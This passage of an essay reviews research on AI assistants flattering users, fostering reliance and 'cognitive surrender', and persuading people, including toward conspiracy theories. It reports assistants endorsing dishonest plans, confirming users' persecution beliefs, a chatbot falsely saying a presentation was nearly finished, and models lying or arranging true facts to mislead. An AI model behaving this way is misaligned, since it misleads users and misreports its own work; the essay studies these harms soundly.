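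This is good evidence that design matters. The model's behaviour changed within days, in both directions, because OpenAI changed its training and instructions, not because it became much more capable. But the quick reversal is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI was responding to an extreme case. A milder tendency to agree with users could last for years without anyone correcting it.

### Experiments with flattering advice

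Cheng, Lee and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) that milder flattery is common. They gave 11 models a total of 11,587 messages in which people described something they had done or planned to do. The models endorsed the user's behaviour 49% more often than people did. Some messages described plainly dishonest plans, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work. The version of GPT-4o they tested dated from November 2024, five months before the update that OpenAI withdrew.

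The comparison counts only answers that clearly took a side. On general advice questions, the typical model did so for 885 of the 3,027 messages, so most of its answers were neutral or endorsed the user only by implication. Another test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. According to the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the models had to give a one-word verdict. Random verdicts would have sided with the poster about half the time, so this result could partly mean that the models were poor judges of such disputes.

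Cheng and colleagues then tested how flattery affects people, in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat the participant's behaviour either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

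| Experiment | Participants | Effect of flattery on feeling in the right, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Effect on willingness to repair the conflict, on the same scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The replies also affected what participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. After a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a flattering one. Flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

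Participants still rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to use the same source again. A company that trained its assistant on such ratings would teach it to flatter. Participants often described flattering models as objective or fair, and flattery had more influence on people who saw the adviser as objective.

Labelling a reply as AI-written made people trust it less but didn't reduce its influence on their judgements. A friendly tone made no difference to their judgements, so a warning label or a more machine-like manner would probably not protect people much.

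These experiments did not include a neutral adviser, because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. The results compare being told "you were right" with being told "you were wrong", so some of the gap may exist because the critical replies made people blame themselves. This matters most for the live chats, where the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous disputes. Some of those participants may have had little to apologise for, and a model instructed to disapprove of them was not giving good advice.

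The effect on willingness to repair a conflict was about a third as large in the live chats as in the first experiment. The experiments differed in several ways, but the smaller effect is what we would expect if people are harder to sway about events they remember than about ones they imagine, and it fits Mercier's claim that people check a message against what they already know. Still, one short conversation changed how people saw a quarrel from their own lives. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions immediately afterwards, so we don't know how many participants later changed their minds or made up with the other person anyway.

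### What Anthropic found in Claude conversations

Laboratory experiments can't show how often assistants affect people's judgement in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, the researchers had language models read and rate the conversations, then worked with the ratings and with summaries of groups of similar conversations.

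The models rated each conversation's potential for three kinds of disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe. The three kinds match the three things that could go wrong for the resident in the forest example.

| Kind of potential disempowerment | What the conversation could do | Most common pattern in moderate and severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Leave the user with false beliefs | The assistant agrees with a doubtful belief instead of questioning it |
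| Value judgement distortion | Replace the user's moral judgement with the assistant's | The assistant passes judgement on someone's character, for example by calling a partner toxic |
| Action distortion | Lead to actions that don't express the user's values | The assistant writes complete messages or plans for the user to carry out |

Severe cases were rare. Severe reality distortion potential, the most common of the three, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But assistants have so many users that rare problems can affect many people. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

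Moderate and severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. They made up less than 1% of conversations about software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use. An average over all conversations therefore understates how common the problem is among people who ask for personal advice.

In some of the severe cases, users described ordinary events such as technical glitches as proof that someone was persecuting them, and the assistant emphatically confirmed it. These conversations tended to escalate because users built on each confirmation. The assistant agreed with what users already believed much more often than it invented claims of its own. In another group, users asked what to send to a romantic interest, and the assistant told them the exact wording, which emojis to use and how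 many hours to wait before replying. They often came back for the next message without having written anything themselves.

A conversation with disempowerment potential has not necessarily harmed anyone. Sharma and colleagues compare it to seeing a doctor, who controls which treatments patients can get and much of what they understand about their illness. This gives the doctor power to mislead them, but most patients are better off for going. Likewise, someone who asks an assistant to write a difficult message may get words that express exactly what they mean.

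The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. In about one conversation in 2,100, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting people. In about one in 5,600, a user seemed to have acted against their own values. Some people sent messages the assistant had written and immediately regretted it, saying the message "wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice don't always go back and tell the assistant, and people with false beliefs usually don't know they have them.

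The ratings are imprecise. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale, but that measure counts a "moderate" as close to either a "mild" or a "severe". The researchers also saw only single conversations, so they would have missed a slow change over months.

Anthropic used its own models to rate conversations with its own product. It had an interest in finding little harm, though it did publish several unflattering results. It also released its instructions for the rating models, so other companies could repeat the study on their own assistants. Outsiders can't check the original conversations, which are private, and the results may not apply to assistants with different training or users.

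### A rise with an uncertain cause

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025, but remained below 10% of the total.

The problem became more common at about the time Anthropic released the more capable Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which might support the view that AI's influence grows with its capability. But the new models alone probably don't explain the increase, because it took several months and their effect should have appeared almost at once. People also talked about personal subjects more often, but this explains only part of the increase, because the problem also became more common within those subjects.

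Users may also have become more willing to tell an assistant about their troubles, or different people may have started to rate conversations. Better models could even make the rate of worrying conversations appear to rise. If users previously gave a thumbs-down mostly when Claude failed at a task, and it now fails less often, fewer of those conversations enter the sample and the worrying ones make up a larger share of it.

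In the same data, conversations with each of the three kinds of potential disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently come to believe something false, presumably because they thought they had learned something true. The share was well below average when users had acted against their own values, probably because many already regretted it. Ratings can therefore help detect harms that users notice during the conversation, but users tend to rate conversations highly when they don't notice the harm.

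Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model also favours disempowering answers. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit such answers and generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best reply from increasingly large groups. If the model favoured disempowering answers, their share of its picks should have risen as the groups grew, but it hardly changed.

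The preference model was therefore less biased than raw user ratings would suggest, but it did nothing to reduce the problem. A model that always avoided disempowering answers could have reduced them substantially by choosing from the same replies. The model that graded the replies was inconsistent, which makes small effects hard to detect. The result fits OpenAI's account of its failed update, in which user ratings outweighed the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

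### Emotional reliance

Some people depend on assistants for comfort and company as well as advice. Cheng and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers reported having serious conversations with AI instead of with people, and nearly half of adults under 30 had asked AI for relationship advice.

In the Claude conversations with the strongest attachment, users most often treated the assistant as a therapist or a romantic partner. Some gave it a name, celebrated anniversaries and kept files so it would remember their relationship. Others consulted it about almost everything they did, including whether to shower or eat first. Most people who depended heavily on Claude also had some human support, but about a quarter seemed to have none they could rely on.

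The more attached or dependent users were, the more often their conversations had disempowerment potential. But people in a crisis may both lean on an assistant and make worse decisions than usual, so the correlation doesn't show that attachment caused the problem. Randomised trials can separate these explanations. Sharma and colleagues cite two, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, that found no clear long-term benefit to psychological health or well-being from sustained use. Luettgau and colleagues also found that people readily follow personal advice from AI. The lack of a clear benefit counts against the claim that assistants make people happier in the long run, but it isn't evidence of harm.

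Companies have a financial reason to encourage reliance. A subscriber who feels she can't manage without her assistant is unlikely to cancel, and an assistant that carries advertising, as ChatGPT has begun to, earns more when people return more often. An advertiser might also pay to influence the advice itself. A woman who asks whether she needs a lawyer for a dispute over her lease would then have to wonder whether a law firm had paid for the answer. Flattery that makes people about 13% more willing to return helps both kinds of business, even if nobody designs the product to flatter.

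### Deferring, offloading and losing a skill

Even an assistant that never flattered people could weaken their judgement if they stopped exercising it. Not all reliance on an assistant has this effect. People defer to an assistant when they accept its answer because they think it is more likely to be right, as they might with a doctor. They offload a task when they hand over a defined piece of work, such as adding up their bills, but still decide what to do with the result. They lose a skill when they need help with something they used to do well on their own.

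A person can defer to an assistant, offload a task or lose a skill without doing the other two. A tenant who defers to an assistant about one clause in her lease may be as good at reading contracts as before. An accountant can offload arithmetic for thirty years and still notice when a total looks wrong. Losing the ability to tell whether a source is trustworthy weakens a person's judgement, while losing the ability to navigate by the stars may not.

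*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) adds a fourth category, "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny. This goes further than offloading, in which they still evaluate the result. It also differs from sensible deference, in which they have some reason to think the adviser is reliable on that subject.

### Accepting wrong answers

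Shaw and Nave tested for surrender with an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions tempt people towards a wrong answer. In a famous question from the original, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered 9,593 questions. Some worked alone, while others could consult an AI assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant give correct answers to some questions and wrong answers to others. People consulted it on more than half of the questions.

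In the first experiment, when the assistant was right, people with access to it were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone. When it was wrong, they were 15 points less accurate. Using it also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. This makes the errors harder to correct, because doubt often prompts people to check.

The pattern persisted under time pressure. It also persisted when people were paid for each correct answer and told how they had done, although this may have weakened it. That counts against the prediction that people will keep checking when they have something at stake, but they might be more careful with a lease or a diagnosis, where the stakes are higher than a small payment in an experiment. People who trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less or scored lower on reasoning tests were more likely to accept wrong answers.

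Relying on the assistant could still be sensible. If it is right with probability *p* and people respond to it as they did in the first experiment, their average accuracy changes by 25*p* − 15(1 − *p*) points, or 40*p* − 15. Accuracy therefore improves whenever the assistant is right more than 37.5% of the time, and would rise by 21 points if it were right 90% of the time. Participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had made their assistant unreliable. People who never opened the chat avoided its mistakes but also missed its correct answers.

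The same reasoning suggests that people can be better off with a better assistant even if they check its answers less. If an assistant gets 10% of its answers wrong and its users catch half of the mistakes, they accept a wrong answer 5% of the time. If a better assistant gets 2% wrong and its users have stopped checking, they accept a wrong answer 2% of the time.

This defence works best when a question has a correct answer and one mistake doesn't matter too much. It is weaker if the remaining mistakes are the serious ones, or if millions of people receive the same mistake at once. It hardly applies to questions such as whether to forgive a friend. An assistant can help with those, but it has no error rate that people could use to judge how far to trust it, and working out what they think may be part of the value of the decision.

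Shaw and Nave treat AI as a third system of thought, alongside psychologists' existing distinction between fast intuition and slow deliberation. A summary from their business school, Wharton Executive Education (2026), describes the third system as equal in influence to the other two in today's decisions. The experiments don't show this, because they didn't compare how much each system contributes to people's everyday decisions. The main result, that people often accepted wrong answers they could have avoided by working alone, doesn't depend on the theory.

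### Whether people lose skills

Accepting an assistant's wrong answer during an experiment doesn't show that a participant has lost a skill. The same person might have solved the next problem alone. To detect a loss, researchers would have to test people without help, let them use an assistant for a long time, and then test them again without it.

Shaw and Nave cite research by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) on doctors who used AI during endoscopies, which are examinations of the inside of the body with a camera. The research suggests that repeatedly deferring to the software can make doctors worse at diagnosis when they work without it. Doctors have years of training and serious reasons to stay alert, so if they lose skills, people with less training probably can too. But spotting abnormalities on a screen is a narrow skill that depends on constant practice. Weighing up a job offer draws on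 many abilities that people also use elsewhere, so the ability to do it may not fade in the same way.

### What daily users think they gain

People who use assistants every day often feel that their judgement has improved. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews, and home and office visits. Participants reported greater agency more often than any other change. They felt better able to finish tasks, organise their thoughts, understand their emotions, deal with other people and, less often, find their way through institutions.

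One participant, a father in Singapore, had known nothing about support for his autistic son and hadn't known what to ask. After using an assistant, he felt able to judge whether the clinicians knew what they were talking about. He was using one source of advice to question another, which is close to the opposite of surrendering his judgement. Other participants credited AI with helping them fix a door, earn more money or leave an unfaithful boyfriend.

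Mistakes did little to discourage people from using AI. An American business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors, and it told her several times that the work was nearly finished. Ten hours before the meeting it failed, and she had to prepare the presentation herself. She kept using the chatbot because she believed it had improved her life overall, including by helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a cult. A medical student who got a false figure when he asked about investments said he had never trusted AI. People may therefore rely heavily on an assistant without believing everything it produces.

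Many of the same people worried about becoming dependent. One man caught himself about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and worked it out in his head instead, because he was afraid of "getting dumb". A woman who enjoyed the longer lunches that AI allowed her also feared she might stop improving herself.

The study relied on people who used AI every day, and those who had tried it and given up might have answered differently. The team came from Google, which sells a competing assistant, and from Gemic, a consultancy. More importantly, people can feel more capable without being more capable. Participants in the experiments on flattery also preferred the replies that made them surer of themselves, and those in the experiments on surrender were more confident even after mistakes. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that feeling more agency may not improve someone's circumstances or abilities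 in the long run.

The participants who reported the largest gains tended to have unpredictable lives and little support from other people. In the Claude conversations, disempowerment potential was also highest among people in difficult circumstances. Both findings could be true, because someone with no lawyer, therapist or close friend has the most to gain from a good adviser but fewer people to tell her when the advice is bad.

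### Designs that might support judgement

Developers could reduce flattery by changing what they reward. They could ask people a month later whether an answer had helped, instead of asking them to rate it straight away. Sharma and colleagues suggest training on such long-term outcomes and having assistants periodically check in with users about how they are using the assistant. A month's delay would catch some of the regrets that immediate ratings miss, but not false beliefs that users still held.

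They also suggest that an assistant that remembers a user's values would be less likely to distort them. But memory could backfire, since OpenAI found that it sometimes made sycophancy worse. An assistant that knows a user cares about loyalty could remind her of this when she is about to abandon a friend, or it could use that knowledge to work out which excuse she would most like to hear.

When asked for advice about a conflict, an assistant could describe how the other person might see things before giving an opinion. The critical replies in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues did this more often, and people who read them were more willing to make amends. No one has yet shown that describing the other person's perspective caused this effect. The researchers also want regulators to require sycophancy tests before a company releases a model, because they doubt that companies will give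 up a feature that users like.

Surrender requires different remedies, because a perfectly honest assistant could still encourage it. Shaw and Nave expect people to think harder when an answer surprises them or is less fluent. An assistant could therefore ask the user for her own answer first, then point out where its own differs. Many users would find this annoying, and it would waste their time on questions they don't care about, so it makes most sense for important decisions and things they want to learn.

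### A trial that would last long enough

Most of the evidence so far comes from single conversations, but the dispute is largely about effects over years. A better trial would recruit several thousand people who rarely use assistants and randomly assign them to four groups for at least a year. The first group would use an ordinary current assistant. The second would use the same model, trained to ask for people's own views and to present other sides. The third would use an older, less capable model trained in the same way as the first group's. The fourth would use only a search engine.

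Comparing the first two groups would show how much design matters, and comparing the first and third would show whether greater capability makes people more dependent. If all three groups judged about as well as the people using search, human judgement would be more resilient than many critics of assistants fear.

Every few months, the researchers would take the assistants away for a day and ask people to solve unfamiliar problems, such as finding the unfair clause in a lease or deciding which of two medical claims to believe. If participants consented at the start, the researchers could also plant occasional harmless errors to see who noticed them. For personal advice, they could ask participants' friends and partners whether quarrels had ended well and, a year later, ask the participants whether they stood by their main decisions.

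Such a trial would be expensive, and many people in the search group would be tempted to use an assistant anyway. The researchers would need a company to supply the older model and train the second version. They would also need to test people again some months after the trial, because a skill that returns with a week's practice is a much smaller loss than one that doesn't.

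## Whether more capable AI is more persuasive

Flattery mostly strengthens what someone already thinks. Researchers have also tested whether AI can move people towards views they don't hold, and whether larger and newer models do this better.

### How researchers measure persuasion

Social psychologists study persuasion mainly as attitude change, which *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) defines as a change in the direction or strength of someone's evaluation of an object, idea or policy. In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Some of them then chat with an AI instructed to argue for it, while a control group chats with an AI about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the policy again.

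Suppose both groups start at an average of 50. After the chats, the first group averages 60 and the control group 51. The effect is 9 points rather than 10, because ratings rose by 1 point even when nobody tried to persuade people.

A 9-point effect is the average change in people's attitudes, not the percentage who changed sides. Everyone might have become 9 points more favourable, or 30% of people might have moved by 30 points while the rest stayed where they were. Some experiments instead measure the share of people who support the policy afterwards, so their figures aren't directly comparable with these.

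### Larger models and different training

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes AI persuasive by having 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The amount of computation used to train the models varied more than ten-thousandfold.

Each tenfold increase in compute added 1.59 points to a model's persuasive effect. At that rate, doubling the compute adds about half a point. Returns diminish because each further gain of 1.59 points takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

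The pattern was clearest among open models that the researchers had post-trained in the same way. Among models that companies had post-trained, a tenfold increase in scale added 0.32 points, with a 95% interval from −1.18 to 1.85. This result does not show a reliable link between scale and persuasiveness, but the interval is too wide to rule out a useful gain.

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believed the two were the same size. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both thought to be much larger. OpenAI's changes in post-training therefore seem to have increased persuasiveness by more than would be expected from a hundredfold increase in compute.

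This fits the view that design matters more than capability, but it doesn't fully separate their effects. Compute is only a rough measure of capability, and post-training can also make a model better at reasoning and following instructions, so the later GPT-4o may have been more capable in general.

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They built a reward model that predicted how much each reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the AI wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of open models by 2.32 points. A small version of Meta's Llama went from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching the older GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive system outside any large company's safeguards. Training models to imitate successful conversations barely helped. The reward model added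 only 0.63 points to models that companies had already post-trained, perhaps because the replies it had to choose from were too similar.

Personalisation mattered even less, adding 0.43 points on average and no more than one point with any method. Some models received a person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and some training methods also used details such as age, gender and party. Fears that AI will persuade people mainly by tailoring arguments to their profiles therefore look exaggerated so far, although an assistant with a year of someone's private conversations has far more information about them than these models did.

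Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. Conversations with AI raised support by 20.3 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay lower, in-state college fees, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5 points. Part of that gap may come from the format, because the video lasted at most a minute and the typical conversation ran to seven turns.

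The researchers conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. The ranking of the models only partly supports this. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok 4 was the least, yet Grok 4 was among the most capable models of its time. xAI reported that it scored about twice as high as a leading OpenAI model on a hard test of expert knowledge. An earlier experiment had found no significant difference in persuasiveness between an older Claude model and humans, which suggests that models have become more persuasive, but the researchers didn't test old and new models side by side.

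### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between AI and elite debaters also included three other groups of people. All of them argued by text with strangers, who weren't told whether their partner was human.

| Human persuaders | Number | Human effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
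| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The tournament began with 1,154 people and lasted three weeks. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the issues that every group argued about, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even the best individual debater had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. Among people who started out against the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

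These results apply to written conversations between strangers. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply, which probably slowed them down. The experiments didn't test whether AI would be more persuasive than a canvasser on a doorstep, who can use her voice and face, or a friend, whom the listener already trusts.

The canvassers were tested on a task close to their own work. Their firm had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, so the researchers gave people a £1 bonus and asked how much of it they would donate to that charity. People who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more than a control group, and people who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. AI persuaded more people to give something, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts. A pound that someone has just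 received is easy to give away, so the trial shows little about large or regular donations.

### Whether the number of claims explains it

Because AI held to roughly human speed and message length only tied with the coached debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues think the important factor is claim density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. AI made about 37 such claims per conversation without those limits and about 12 with them.

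Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect any difference in persuasive effect between unrestricted AI and humans. In the earlier experiments with 19 models, each extra claim was also associated with an increase of about 0.3 points in persuasive effect. Instructions to use facts and evidence made a model 27% more persuasive than a simple instruction to persuade, while instructions to appeal to people's moral values made it less persuasive.

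This also explains why coaching helped the debaters so little. Coaching led them to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the expected gain is half a point, far too small for the experiment to detect.

The number of claims doesn't seem to fully explain persuasiveness. Coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they tied with an AI that made about 12. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims, or people gave more weight to the few they heard. The experiment also changed speed, length and number of claims together, so it can't show which mattered most.

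Chen and colleagues cast more doubt on the account. They gave models the same instructions to rely on information and found no overall advantage, though the effect depended on the model.

| Model | Effect with a simple instruction, in percentage points | Effect with the information instruction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
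| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

Using named sources and numbers was almost unrelated to how much people changed their minds. Urging people to act, for example by calling their representative, was most strongly related. This doesn't prove that such appeals work, because a chatbot may be more likely to make them once someone has started to agree with it. Chen and colleagues studied only two issues, minimum wages and student fees, which many Americans had probably heard argued before. New facts might matter more on less familiar subjects.

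### Changing minds and getting people to act

People can accept an argument without acting on it, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A roughly seven-minute conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

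The AI systems and instructions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the second experiment, telling the AI to give information about the issue was among the best of eight instructions at changing attitudes but the worst at getting people to sign. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for an instruction that let the AI combine all the strategies. The researchers could easily have missed a modest link between attitudes and action, because they had only eight instructions to compare and the best and worst differed so little.

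Attitudes changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. A campaign could therefore gain a lot from AI by getting its existing supporters to act, even if nobody changed their mind. Claim density may explain much of how AI changes opinions, but it doesn't explain how AI gets supporters to act.

### How long the effects last

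In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 people from their contest between AI and human experts rate the same policies again after a median of ten months. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising trial, neither AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much people donated from a new bonus.

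The researchers hadn't registered a plan for the follow-up in advance, and many of the original participants didn't take part. Still, an effect that lasts ten months is unlikely to come only from people telling researchers what they want to hear. It also counts against the idea that AI succeeds merely by overwhelming people. Psychologists generally expect attitudes to last longer when people have thought carefully about the arguments than when they have relied on cues such as how expert a source seems. In that case, AI's influence should have faded faster than that of slower human persuaders. AI kept at least as large a share of its initial effect as the human persuaders did, although the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

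The effect shrank by about six-sevenths in ten months, which supports the view that influence stays bounded, at least for a single conversation. A campaign would have to reach people shortly before a vote, or keep reaching them. Someone who talks to an assistant every day could hear the same slant hundreds of times. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether each conversation would renew the effect of the last, or whether the person would get used to the slant and discount it.

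### Influence through writing assistants

AI can also change opinions without arguing with anyone. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set to suggest text favouring one side as they wrote. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it. They were also more likely to hold that opinion in a survey afterwards.

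Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, found that biased suggestions shifted people's attitudes in two experiments with 2,582 participants. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests in schools and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be able to vote. Most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were influencing them. The researchers warned people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, but "nothing helped", co-author Mor Naaman told Scientific American.

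The suggestions also changed opinions more than ready-made arguments for the same position did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. One likely reason is that people who accept a suggestion have, in effect, written the opinion themselves. Psychologists have long known that stating a view can lead someone to adopt it. A student who accepts half a sentence in favour of standardised tests has to finish it, and may then feel that the opinion is her own.

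Influence through autocomplete suggestions doesn't require a long conversation or an especially capable model. The first of these experiments predates all the models in the persuasion contests. Better models might increase this influence because people would accept more of their suggestions, but a company could increase it just as easily by adding autocomplete to every email program. Models that are better at persuasion may get more attention in the debate about AI, but simple suggestions may reach more people.

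People can pick up a bias from an AI system even when they aren't discussing opinions with it. In experiments reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people who repeatedly worked with biased AI systems became more biased themselves, including when the system was a popular image generator.

In all the writing experiments, the researchers chose the bias and made it consistent. A commercial assistant might lean one way on taxes and another on schools, or barely lean at all, and outsiders would struggle to tell which. *Playing with the dials of belief* notes that people outside the main AI companies have little insight into how those companies choose their assistants' settings, how often they change them and what the overall effects are.

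### Conspiracy theories and the truth

The same persuasive ability can correct mistaken beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that short conversations with an AI produced a lasting reduction in people's belief in conspiracy theories. Later versions of the experiment suggested that the effect came mostly from facts and evidence, and that it held even when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

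Old conspiracy theories are the easiest to rebut, because people have spent decades collecting the evidence. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested conversations with an AI within days of two attacks: the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants already suspected a conspiracy. The conversations reduced belief in their own theory by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a conversation about something else, and worked better than a list of the known facts.

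After the assassination attempt on Trump, almost nothing was known about the gunman, so the AI used fewer facts and more often urged people to wait for evidence or asked what would change their minds. It still reduced belief, which is another sign that AI can persuade without making many claims.

The later effects were mixed. Two months after the Trump experiment, people who had talked to the AI were less likely to think the truth about a second attempt on his life would stay hidden. The conversation in the Kirk experiment had no detectable effect on what people believed a month later about a church shooting in Michigan, though it slightly reduced their belief in conspiracies in general.

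These experiments would be more reassuring if AI were better at promoting true beliefs than false ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. The AI argued for or against the theory, and was allowed to lie in all but one experiment.

| AI system | Change in belief when it argued for the theory, in points | Change when it argued against, in points |
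|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, the AI was not clearly more persuasive when it argued for the truth. People even rated its arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than its arguments against them. The newer models changed people's beliefs more than GPT-4o did, both toward and away from the theories, as we would expect if more capable models are more persuasive. But this comparison is across experiments with separate participants and somewhat different procedures.

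When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote a conspiracy theory, it usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. GPT-5.2 was at least as advanced as the other new models, so its different behaviour came from its developer's choices. A single instruction to stick to accurate claims made GPT-4o much worse at spreading conspiracy theories but hardly affected its ability to rebut them.

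Corrections also worked. After GPT-4o without safeguards had promoted a theory, a second conversation exposing the model's false claims left participants believing the theory less than they had at the start. People were also more cautious in public than in private. Arguments against a theory greatly changed what they said they would post on social media, while arguments for it had little effect. People who used AI often were harder to persuade, but those who trusted it more were easier to persuade. Experience may teach people some resistance, but frequent users could also differ from others in other ways.

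GPT-4o still raised belief by 4.6 points when instructed to be truthful, apparently by choosing accurate but suggestive facts and leaving out their context. For example, someone could learn that governments have experimented with changing the weather and wrongly conclude that the trails behind aeroplanes are poison. Checking each claim separately wouldn't catch this, because every claim could be true.

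In ordinary political persuasion, accuracy tends to fall as models become more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall. Instructing the more persuasive version of GPT-4o to use information reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. In the settings that made AI most persuasive, its effect reached 15.9 points and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate. But the false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent evidence, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. Accuracy may fall because models make more mistakes when they produce many claims quickly.

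### When persuasion becomes manipulation

An AI that invents evidence for a conspiracy theory manipulates people, because it exploits their reliance on facts they can't check. An AI that arranges true facts to suggest a false conclusion does the same thing more subtly. It is harder to judge whether an AI is manipulating someone when it gives them a great many true and relevant claims in support of a position that reasonable people hold.

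Suppose a campaign's chatbot gives a voter 37 accurate claims in favour of a new railway in 15 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why so many claims might persuade her. Each claim might add a little to the case, or one might happen to address what she cares about. In both cases, the chatbot has appealed to her reasoning. But she might also assume that a side with so much to say must be right. A campaign that relied on this mental shortcut would be manipulating her, even though its claims were accurate.

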